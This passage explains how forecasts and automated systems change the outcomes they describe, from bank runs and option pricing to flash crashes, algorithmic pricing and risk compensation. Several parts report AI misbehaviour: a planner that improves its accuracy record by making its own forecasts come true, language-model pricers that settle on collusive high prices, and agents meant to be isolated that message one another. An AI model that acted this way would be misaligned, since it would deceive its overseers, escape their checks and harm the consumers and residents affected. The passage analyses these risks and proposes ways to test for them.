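Even a small jump in an event's probability as the forecast changes can make a correct forecast impossible. In an example from Perdomo, a forecaster announces a probability p, and the event then happens with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, or p − 0.01 if p is higher. Announcing 0.5 makes the probability 0.51, and announcing 0.501 makes it 0.491. Every announcement is wrong, but only by one percentage point.

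The forecaster can avoid this by choosing at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly above it. The errors then cancel on average, and the forecasts pass every calibration test that changes smoothly with the forecast. But they are nearly useless, because they always put the chance at about one half. The most accurate forecaster here instead pushes the outcome to an extreme. Announcing 0 makes the event happen only 1% of the time, and announcing 1 makes it happen 99% of the time. Either announcement has an average squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for the calibrated forecasts.

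In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### Several correct forecasts

R can also have more than one fixed point, so more than one forecast can come true. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the classic case, a bank run, in 1948. Suppose 10% of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money this week whatever happens, and the others will withdraw only if they expect more than 40% to do so. A forecast that 10% will withdraw comes true, and so does a forecast that everyone will. A forecast of 50% is wrong because it leads everyone to withdraw. A forecaster can't tell from the bank's accounts which outcome will happen, because the same accounts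 are consistent with both.

Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run, from people who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding a jam. In his model, people revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, the group settles into a stable pattern, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. If nearly everyone does what they expect others to do, a fully believed public forecast can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster's main problem is being believed.

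This gives a trusted forecaster considerable power over the outcome. In the election example, the candidate loses if the published forecast is 0.46 but wins with 52% of the vote if it is 0.55. Palacio-Vera notes that forecasters who knew exactly how much their followers believed them could publish a false prediction while privately holding a correct one.

### The Black-Scholes formula

Traders buy and sell based on financial models, so finance provides some of the best-documented cases of models that change what they describe. The most famous case involves options, which give the holder the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) an asset at a set price on or before a given date.

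Option pricing theory values an option by the cost of copying its payoffs with shares and borrowing. Suppose a share costs £100 today and will be worth either £120 or £90 next month, and ignore interest. An option to buy the share next month for £105 will then be worth either £15 or nothing. A trader who borrows £45 and buys half a share for £50 will end up with the same amounts, £60 − £45 = £15 or £45 − £45 = £0. This copy costs the trader £5, so the option should cost £5. If it sells for £7, the trader can sell the option, buy the copy and keep £2 without risk. The calculation doesn't use the probability that the share will rise.

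Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton, the sociologist's son, extended this reasoning in 1973 to a share whose price moves continuously. For a call option that the holder can use only on its final date, on a share that pays no dividends, the formula is

C = S · N(d₁) − K · e^(−rT) · N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) · T] ÷ (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is the price of the option, S the price of the share, K the price at which the holder may buy, T the time left and r the interest rate. The volatility σ measures how much the share's price typically varies, and N(d) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below d. The first term of the formula is the value of the shares in the copy, like the £50 above, and the second is the loan, like the £45.

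The trader must keep adjusting the copy as the share price moves. The formula therefore assumes that trading is free and continuous, that traders can borrow easily and sell shares they don't own, that volatility is constant and that prices never jump.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, the year the Black-Scholes formula was published. Early prices there often differed substantially from the formula's, but the fit later became very close. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, give two reasons. Markets changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate, and traders used the theory in arbitrage, buying options that looked cheap by the formula and selling those that looked expensive. This trading pushed prices toward the formula's. Black helped by selling sheets of theoretical prices that traders could carry onto the trading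 floor.

In 1987 the economist Stephen Ross called option pricing, judged by its ability to explain data, "the most successful theory not only in finance, but in all of economics" (quoted in MacKenzie 2003, *An Equation and Its Worlds*). The stock market crashed that October, and the theory has never fit the data as well since.

Putting an option's market price into the formula and solving for σ gives the volatility that the price implies. If the formula held, all options on the same share index with the same final date would give the same σ. Before the crash they roughly did. Since then, options that pay out only after a steep fall in the index have implied a much higher volatility than the rest, because traders charge extra for protection against a crash.

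### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

The crash involved portfolio insurance, a strategy that came from option theory. A pension fund that owns shares can protect itself by buying put options, but it can also copy the options by selling shares as prices fall and buying them back as prices rise. Firms offered this as a service, using computers to calculate the right ratio of shares to cash at each level of the market. Most of them adjusted the ratio by trading index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole share index, which was quicker and cheaper than trading the shares.

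The Brady report on the crash (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 to $90 billion of shares at the time, after growing more than fourfold during 1987. The typical model required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall in the market.

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October. The government announced a larger trade deficit than markets had expected, and members of a congressional committee proposed a tax change that would make takeovers less attractive. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $530 million of shares that day, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. By then the market had fallen about 10%. Under their models, they needed to sell at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One insurer told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

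Other traders could see that the insurers would sell, and some sold shares first, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. On Monday 19 October three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold futures worth another $2.8 billion. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure from futures to shares. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day.

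A rough calculation shows why the growth of the strategy mattered. If insurers sell 2% of their holdings for each 1% fall in the market, $60 billion of insured shares produce $1.2 billion of sales. If each billion dollars of sales lowers prices by another 0.5% (an invented figure), an initial fall of 1% causes a further 0.6%, which causes 0.36%, and so on, to a total of 2.5%. With $15 billion insured, the same initial fall would have grown to only 1.2%, and with $90 billion, to 10%. If the insured total did reach $60 billion, $15 billion is about the most it can have been at the start of 1987.

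A pension fund that tested portfolio insurance on its own would have found that it worked, because one fund's sales hardly move the market. The Task Force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity". There were enough buyers for the usual amount of selling, but not for so many funds selling at once. Portfolio insurance had also helped push prices up beforehand, because pension fund managers who felt protected bought more shares.

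Portfolio insurance was one of several causes of the October 1987 crash. The GAO, which audits for the US Congress, blamed a combination of macroeconomic, political, psychological and trading factors in its *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988). London's market was already down 10% by midday on the Monday, though it had been closed on Friday and was partly catching up. The Task Force named the trade figures and the tax proposal as triggers, but held insurers, a few mutual funds and the traders who anticipated their selling responsible for much of the decline that followed. Its figures show heavy selling by insurers, but can't show how far prices would have fallen without it.

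The crash almost caused a run of the kind that Merton's father had described. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) recounts how banks refused credit to securities firms because they feared the firms would fail. Without credit, the firms could have been forced to sell their shares, making failure more likely. Federal Reserve officials telephoned leading bankers and pressed them to keep lending. The calls changed what each bank expected the others to do, and most kept lending.

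### Was the formula simply right?

Perhaps market prices moved towards the Black-Scholes formula because it was correct, and traders who ignored it lost money until they learned better. On this view, the formula's use only helped traders find the correct prices sooner. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, adds that because markets are things people do, economic theory is necessarily part of them, but not in a very interesting sense. The claim at the other extreme is that any formula would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it. MacKenzie himself calls this claim crude.

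The copying argument shows why an arbitrary formula would have failed. If traders had believed that the option in the example was worth £8, anyone could have sold it to them at that price, made a copy for £5 and kept the difference. Those traders would have run out of money or changed their minds.

Data on when and where prices moved towards the formula could help to separate the remaining explanations. If the formula fitted because trading had become cheaper and easier, prices should also have moved towards it in markets where few traders knew it. If traders' use of the formula produced the fit, prices should have moved when and where they adopted it. In Chicago, trading became cheaper and easier over the same years that traders adopted the formula, so the improving fit alone can't show how much each contributed.

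After the 1987 crash, traders went on using the formula but prices no longer matched it, so widespread use isn't enough to make a formula true. The crash is also evidence that the formula wasn't simply right. With volatility of 20% a year, a typical daily move is about 1.3%. On 19 October 1987 the main index futures fell 29%, more than 20 times as much, and a fall that large is practically impossible under the formula's assumptions. Before the crash, option prices had matched the formula partly because traders gave little weight to such a fall.

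MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* also describes cases where people's use of a model creates events that contradict its assumptions. If portfolio insurance did much to turn a decline into a collapse, option theory helped to produce the kind of price jump that it assumes will not happen. A reasonable reading of the evidence is that the formula's logic limited which prices could last, traders' use of it brought prices closer to the ones it predicted, and overconfidence in it contributed to the later failure. The last part is the least certain because it rests largely on one crash.

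### Trading signals that weaken after publication

Researchers have better evidence on trading signals, because there are many of them and each has a publication date. A signal is a feature of a share, such as a recent rise in its price, that has gone with higher or lower returns in the past. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) compared the returns from trading on each of 97 signals from academic papers in three periods: the years the original researchers had studied, the years between then and publication, and the years after publication.

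The signals' returns were on average 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication than in the original data, and 58% lower after publication. Investors could hardly have learned of most signals from the papers before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck or selective searching. They attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

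Two other patterns support this reading. Returns fell more after publication for signals whose original returns were higher. Returns were also higher for signals pointing to shares that are risky or costly to trade, where investors would find it harder to remove the opportunity. But other things, such as trading costs, may have changed around the time of publication, so the 32-point estimate is somewhat uncertain.

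Trading on a forecast of the right price can make the forecast come true, while trading on a forecast of a future profit tends to reduce that profit. Traders who buy an option because it is priced below the value a formula gives push its price towards that value. Those who buy a share because a signal predicts a rise push its price up now, which leaves less of the rise for later.

### Risk models that create risk

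Banks also use models to limit how much they can lose. A common measure, value at risk, is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, this is about 2.33 × the daily volatility × the value of the holding. A bank with a limit of £10 million can hold about £430 million of shares when volatility is 1% a day. If volatility rises to 2%, it must sell half of them.

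Selling assets when a model's estimate of risk exceeds a set limit is prudent for one bank. But if many banks use similar data and limits, a rise in volatility makes them all sell together. Prices fall, measured volatility rises, and their limits require further sales. The model's estimate is based on a period when these forced sales were small, so it leaves out the risk that banks create by following the model.

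In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2003) call this kind of danger endogenous because shocks arise or grow within the system. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. The sideways forces of many walkers tend to cancel out because people don't normally walk in step. But when the bridge moved slightly, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which brought them into time with the movement and increased it. Similarly, Danielsson and Shin argue, risk models work well while traders act independently and fail when falling prices make them all act alike.

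### Publishing a plan is an intervention

A reviewer who publishes or approves a plan also changes what people expect. A draft of the city's traffic plan may have little effect, but people find it more believable once the council approves it, so more shops and house buyers act on it before work starts. The plan's forecast might have been accurate if nobody had known about the plan. The reviewer should therefore ask for three forecasts, one assuming that nobody knows about the plan, one that people half believe it, and one that they fully understand it.

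If these forecasts differ, the reviewer can ask whether the published figure accounts for the effect of publishing it. The council could test its traffic forecasts by publishing them for randomly chosen roads and comparing the results with those on the other roads. The comparison would be imperfect because drivers who leave one road move to others, but it would give some idea of how strongly they react to the forecasts.

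A plan with several self-consistent outcomes needs a different remedy. Suppose shopkeepers will stay in the centre only if they expect most of the others to stay. A forecast of a busy centre and a forecast of an empty one may then each come true if shopkeepers believe it, and more data about the shops won't show which will happen. The council can change the incentives, for instance by promising that if trade collapses, it will cover the rent of any shop that stays. Governments do something similar when they insure bank deposits, which removes most depositors' reason to join a run. A guarantee may cost little if people believe it, but the reviewer has to check that the council could pay if they don't.

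The reviewer also needs to know how many others will follow the same advice. A plan to buy electric buses in the third year may be sound for one city, but if fifty cities receive it from the same AI system, they may bid up the price. A trial in one city wouldn't reveal this, just as one pension fund's experience didn't reveal the danger of portfolio insurance.

An AI planner can also build a record of accurate forecasts by influencing the outcomes it predicts. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider an AI system that is scored on the accuracy of its answers while those answers influence the world. A reader commenting on an earlier post, *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, explained that such a system can raise its score by predicting more accurately or by making the outcome easier to predict. In Perdomo's example, making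 the outcome easier to predict cuts the squared error from 0.25 to 0.01. If the planner forecasts that a neighbourhood will decline and landlords therefore stop repairing its houses, the forecast may come true and improve the planner's record. To find out whether the planner foresaw the decline or caused it, the reviewer would need to compare the neighbourhood with similar ones for which the planner kept its forecasts private.

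## Automated decision systems that react to one another

An AI system that influences the outcomes it predicts also changes the data its developers will use to train the next version. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely, and any default then goes into the bank's records as evidence for the prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it is about, and they work out what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data it has altered.

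### One model and its own data

Suppose a streaming service predicts that a new film will attract θ thousand viewers, and promotes each film in proportion to its prediction. Because of the promotion, the real audience averages 10 + εθ thousand, where ε measures how strongly the prediction affects the audience. Every month the service retrains its model, setting the next prediction to the average audience that followed the last one.

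If ε is 0.5 and the first prediction is zero, the predictions run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on towards 20, where they would stop changing because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. If ε is 1.2, they run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and keep growing until they reach a limit outside the formula, such as the number of subscribers.

The general condition has the same form. Perdomo and colleagues define ε as the most that the distribution of the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Retraining settles on a single model if

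ε < γ/β

where γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curves upward around the best model, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the error changes. For squared error γ equals β, so the limit is 1, as in the film example. The condition can't be relaxed in general, because the researchers constructed cases beyond it in which retraining never settles. If reactions jump, as Holmes's did, retraining can also alternate between two predictions for ever.

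Retraining takes more rounds to converge as ε approaches the limit. Starting from zero, the film service gets within 1% of its final prediction after 7 rounds if ε is 0.5, but needs 44 rounds if ε is 0.9. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the same measure of feedback also determines whether a forecaster can attach valid margins of error to the predictions. Strong feedback may therefore invalidate a planner's stated margins too, so a reviewer can't rely on them to account for it.

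### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performatively stable models from performatively optimal ones. A model is stable if no other model has a smaller error on the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data would return the same model. A model is optimal if no other model has a smaller error when each is tested on the data that result from its own use.

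An example with invented figures, adapted from their biased coin, shows the difference between stable and optimal predictions. Half the pupils in a school have a 70% chance of passing an exam and the other half have a 30% chance. Teachers give more time to pupils whom the school expects to pass, so for every point a prediction is above or below 50%, the pupil's real chance moves 0.2 of a point in the same direction. The stable predictions are 75% and 25%, which exactly match the real chances that result. The optimal predictions are 83% and 17%, which lead to real chances of 77% and 23%. These predictions are wrong by almost seven points, but their average squared error is slightly smaller than that of the stable predictions, 0.183 instead of 0.188, because they move the real chances closer to 100% and 0%. Neither stability nor optimality measures whether the pupils are better off.

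When reactions are weak, the stable and optimal models lie close together, and Perdomo and colleagues give an upper bound on the distance between them that is proportional to ε. When reactions are stronger, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which ε lies between half the convergence limit and the limit itself, and retraining settles on the model with the largest error.

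*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a developer who retrains repeatedly and then picks one of the resulting models at random will reach stability efficiently, with no assumption about how the data react. But a stable model can still be inaccurate. If the film service with ε = 1.2 caps its predictions at 100,000 viewers, they climb to 100,000 and stay there, which counts as stable even though the real audience is then 130,000.

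The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a simpler remedy, which is to slow retraining and prevent large jumps. This would help the agency in the last section whose wheat forecasts overshot further every year. If the agency moved each forecast only halfway towards the latest price, the forecast would go from 220 to 195 and then 201, close to the correct 200. Halfway steps wouldn't help the film service with ε = 1.2, whose predictions would still grow by about 10% a round.

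Language models have a similar feedback loop if they learn from text that earlier models wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports that its results on retraining language models resemble the results on performative stability.

### Two rules that were harmless separately

A developer who measures ε for one system can miss instability that arises when a second system reacts to the same data. Suppose two streaming services promote the same film, each predicts the film's total audience, and that audience averages 10 + 0.6 times the first service's prediction + 0.6 times the second's. An auditor who examines either service while the other's prediction stays fixed finds ε = 0.6 and expects retraining to settle. When both retrain, the effects add up to 1.2 and the predictions keep growing. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) uses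 conditions under which several predictors that retrain together reach a single stable equilibrium. With only one predictor, these conditions reduce to the condition above.

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon ran into this problem without using any machine learning. The biologist Michael Eisen describes it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A researcher in his laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies starting at $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

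Eisen watched the prices for a week and worked out the sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a margin to cover buying a copy elsewhere if anyone ordered one.

Each rule is reasonable alone. If the rival's price stays at $100, the first rule gives $99.83 and the second gives $127.06, and neither price moves again. Together they multiply the price in every cycle by

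0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

which is an increase of about 27% a day, enough to double the price every three days. On 18 April bordeebook's copy reached $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. At 27% a day, the climb from $134.97 to the peak takes about 51 days.

Once Eisen knew both rules, he could forecast the prices to several digits, so the episode did not involve a predictability horizon. Neither seller had looked at the two rules together or set a maximum price. Nobody was hurt, but automated rules can also interact in markets where many people have money at stake.

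### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5 to 6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the opening of the SEC's official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, investigated jointly with the CFTC, which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their findings.

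At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program set the selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had sold as many contracts once before, over more than five hours, partly by hand and partly with software that also took price and time into account. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

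High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although other investors had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. In one stretch of 14 seconds the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Orders to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.

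A rough calculation shows how the program's own sales could make it sell more. If each contract it sells sets off k contracts of trading by others, that sale adds 1 + k contracts to the next minute's volume, and the program responds by selling 0.09 × (1 + k) more. Its sales keep growing only if k is above about ten. In a calm market, one sale would rarely set off so much trading, so a test on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong. In a panic, when automated traders pass the same contracts back and forth, k can reach that level much more easily. It is hard to estimate k for that afternoon because many other people had their own reasons to sell, including worries about Greek government debt.

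Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the records of all 15,422 accounts that traded the contract that day and classified 16 as high-frequency traders. The combined holdings of these 16 looked much the same on the day of the crash as on the three days before it. The paper concludes that the fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, because they took the last contracts on offer at each price just before the price moved. In calm conditions this makes prices change a few milliseconds sooner. Under heavy selling it deepened the fall, and slower traders who would normally have steadied the price were overwhelmed.

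The summary's figures suggest that the sale was large enough to turn investors as a group from net buyers into net sellers. In the 13 minutes of the fall, investors reducing their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, and those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The gap of about 30,000 is smaller than the 35,000 that the program sold in that time. This inference assumes that the others would have traded the same way without the program, which nobody can verify.

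Two kinds of trading pause then had opposite effects. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all trading in the contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to recover. Meanwhile, many firms' own safeguards stopped them from trading individual shares so that staff could check the situation. These pauses protected each firm, but so many firms withdrew together that there were no buyers for some sell orders. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

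The regulators responded by testing a rule that stops trading in a share on all US markets at once for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening. The recovery began straight after a pause, which suggests that pauses work, but buyers attracted by the low price might have come back anyway.

### Why systems that learn may never settle

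The sellers' rules and the fund's program were fixed, but systems that learn from one another change their rules. Their behaviour can become chaotic even in a children's game.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players of rock–paper–scissors. Each adjusts how often it plays each move by the rule

growth rate of a move's frequency = the move's average score − the player's average score

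so moves that do better than average become more common. If one player favours rock, the other learns to play paper, the first then learns scissors, and so on. When a tie scores nothing, this chase follows a regular pattern. The researchers then made a tie worth a little to one player and cost the other the same amount. With a tie worth 0.25, learning was chaotic from three of the five starting points for which they list Lyapunov exponents, and with 0.5 from four. Chaotic and regular paths lie so close together that nobody can tell in advance which kind will follow from an arbitrary start.

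The largest exponent at 0.25 is about 0.049, so measuring the players' habits ten times more accurately would extend a forecast by only about 47 units of time. In one unit, a move that scores one point above average becomes about 2.7 times as common.

Sato and colleagues argue that intelligent players can still play chaotically in this game. If an opponent's habits change in a regular pattern, a player with even a crude ability to extrapolate can exploit them, so such a pattern should not survive among clever players. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium, playing each move a third of the time, or become chaotic. In both cases neither player can gain by forecasting the other.

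Chaos is more common in more complicated games. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) randomly generated two-player games with 50 moves for each player. The players' strategies tended to settle when one player's gain was the other's loss and the players forgot old results quickly. When their payoffs were unrelated and their memories long, the strategies tended to cycle or become chaotic. Some moves stayed almost unused for long periods, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷², and then suddenly became common. Payoffs swung in bursts separated by quiet spells, as prices do in financial markets. Galla and Farmer suspect that some games cannot be learned by any method that relies on past data, because the chaos has too many dimensions for any realistic record to capture.

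*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) extends the analysis to more players and finds that the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds that learning might be chaotic even with two players and two moves each.

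Chaos doesn't always lower players' average scores. In Sato and colleagues' rock–paper–scissors game, players score on average exactly what they would at equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a worse case, in which many learners with largely the same interests do worse on average than at equilibrium because they keep failing to coordinate and so waste shared resources. If software at fifty junctions learned separately how to time the lights, a city would have more reason to worry about this second kind of chaos than the first.

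These results all come from mathematical models of learning. Galla and Farmer compared their model's settings with those that fit people's behaviour in laboratory games, and found that real decisions may well fall near or inside the chaotic range, but most of those experiments used small games. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* also accepts that people would probably change how they learn as a game went on. The developers of learning software might do the same, so the models give testers a reason to look for chaos but are weaker evidence that they will find it.

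### Prices that rise without an agreement

Learning systems can also settle smoothly on a result that is bad for everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) simulated competing sellers that set prices using Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. The programs consistently learned to charge more than sellers in ordinary competition would, even though they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

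Retaliation kept the prices up. Suppose two shops each earn £100 a day if both charge a low price and £150 if both charge a high one, while a shop that undercuts the other earns £200. If the other shop responds by charging the low price for three days, the shop that undercut it earns £500 over the four days instead of £600. Undercutting is less profitable, so the high price lasts. Calvano and colleagues found this pattern by forcing one program to cut its price. The other program cut its own price in response, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

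Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Profit margins rose after adoption only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted the software, so a regulator who watched just one of them adopt it would have seen no effect on margins. The rise took about a year to appear, which fits programs that were slowly learning not to undercut each other. The evidence for learned cooperation is indirect, because stations that buy such software may differ from the rest in other ways and the researchers could not see the programs.

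Language models appear to reach the same result faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language models set prices in simulated markets and quickly arrived at high ones. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how high the prices were.

### Large groups of AI agents

Groups of language-model agents can also acquire habits that no member has alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired agents and had them try to choose the same name for something. Groups came to use one name without central direction. The groups sometimes developed a strong preference for particular names even when agents tested individually had shown none.

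Testing agents separately also assumes they will stay separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 AI agents meant to work in isolation had been messaging one another.

### Testing systems together

Suppose the council's traffic plan combines software that times the signals, software that sets parking prices and a navigation service that chooses routes for drivers. Each supplier can show that its own product works, as each bookseller could have done. These tests are useful because a product that fails alone will probably also fail alongside the others, but they don't measure how the products affect one another.

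The easiest joint test is to trace a small change round the loop. The tester raises one price or one traffic count by 1%, lets every system respond in turn, and measures the change when it returns. Anything above 1% is a warning that the loop amplifies changes. For the booksellers, the change would have come back as about 1.27%. The result holds only for the conditions tested. To cover a market like that of May 2010, the tester would have to repeat the test with few buyers, heavy selling and some of the usual participants missing.

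Small changes reveal little about systems that settle on a bad result, because such systems return to it after a disturbance. The tester can instead force one system to depart from its usual behaviour, as Calvano and colleagues did, and record how the others respond. If a private car park's software responds to every price cut by a rival with several days of low prices, and both car parks' prices then drift back up, drivers are probably paying too much. The tester should also compare the settled result with a sensible baseline, such as last year's prices adjusted for costs.

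Learning systems need to be run together for a long time, from many starting points. Comparing two runs that start almost identically shows whether small differences grow, and so roughly how far ahead anyone can forecast the details. The averages over all the runs show whether the group does worse than a fixed rule would. It also helps to vary the number of systems, since ten copies may settle into a stable pattern when a thousand would not. Some runs can also let the systems communicate, even if the design forbids it.

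None of this covers systems that are missing from the test. The navigation company may refuse to share its software, and a new delivery firm may arrive next year with its own software. The council can test with plausible substitutes and repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes its product, but it can't identify every future participant in advance.

Some protections hold whatever the other systems do. A maximum price of $500 in either bookseller's rule would have stopped the climb at a few hundred dollars, and a reviewer could have checked it by reading one line. The council can require that parking charges stay within fixed limits and that no signal stays red for more than two minutes. It can also ask who can pause every system at once, and whether the junctions would still work if each supplier's safeguard switched off its own part on the same evening.

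## People who offset the effect of an intervention

A maximum price set in one seller's software holds whatever the other sellers do. Measures aimed at people are less reliable, because people still want the same things and can look for other ways to get them. Drivers may use a safer car to go faster, owners of an efficient air conditioner may run it for longer, and burglars may move to a street the police don't patrol. Unlike the people in the Lucas critique, they don't need to form expectations about a new policy, only to notice that something has become safer, cheaper or harder.

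The offset is the share of an intervention's expected benefit that people's responses take away. At 100% the intervention has no net benefit, and above 100% it makes things worse.

### Safer cars and riskier driving

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that he could find no benefit from the first US car safety regulations, introduced in 1966. He told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that the rules, which required seat belts and other devices, had caused more accidents but made each one less harmful. He argued that drivers weigh the time saved by going faster against the danger, so some speed up when a seat belt reduces the danger to them. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect.

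Driving would have to change a lot to fully offset the benefit of seat belts. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 35,000 people a year died in cars on US roads, and about 5,000 died outside them. Laboratory evidence suggests that seat belts prevent 40 to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. If everyone started wearing a belt that cut the risk of death in a crash by 45%, and drove as before, deaths inside cars would fall to 19,250 and total deaths from 40,000 to 24,250. Accidents would have to become 65% more frequent to bring the total back to 40,000.

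Researchers can test whether seat belts lead to riskier driving by counting deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, because a car's belts can affect those deaths only by changing how people drive. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) applied this test to all US states from 1983 to 1997, when nearly every state passed a belt law. Because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, the paper followed each state over time and used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. Belt use clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. A simple comparison without these adjustments had seemed to support Peltzman, because states with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars.

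Cohen and Einav's main estimates are compatible with a partial offset but not a full one. The estimates are consistent with anything from a small fall in deaths outside cars to a rise that would cancel about two-fifths of the lives saved inside them.

The laws also saved fewer lives than the government had predicted. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official figure was 5,536. They attribute the gap to the road safety agency's measure of belt use, which came from drivers involved in fatal crashes, and not to riskier driving. When an intervention achieves less than forecast, the forecast may have been wrong.

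One of their results remained unexplained. In one version of the analysis, laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars. Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated the work with data up to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022). The increase was no longer statistically significant, while the same laws still cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. But when they gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in three of four estimates for states that had tightened an existing law. Some drivers may have become less careful, but any such effect is too small or too unstable to show up reliably.

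Studies of car safety rules in general also disagree about the size of the offset. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the direct effect of the safety devices was much larger. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, estimated that the federal standards prevented about 37,000 deaths in 1975–1978. Regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most earlier tests had found some offset, but those tests used aggregate data, which can't show how individual drivers responded.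 By 2016 Peltzman was calling his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". He said his critics accepted the basic theory and disputed only the size of the response in particular cases.

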